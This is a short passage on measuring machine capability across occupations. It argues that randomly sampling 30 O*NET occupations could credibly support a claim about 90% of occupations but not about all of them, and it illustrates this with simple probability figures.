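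A less subjective rule would be to test machines on occupations picked at random. Suppose machines passed in all 30 occupations of a random sample. If they could do only 90% of occupations, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the result would be good evidence that they could do more than 90%, but not that they could do all of them. If machines failed at exactly one of O*NET's 900 or so occupations, a sample of 30 would miss it about 97% of the time. Somebody could therefore realistically settle a question about 90% of occupations, while a question about every occupation would require testing nearly all of them.
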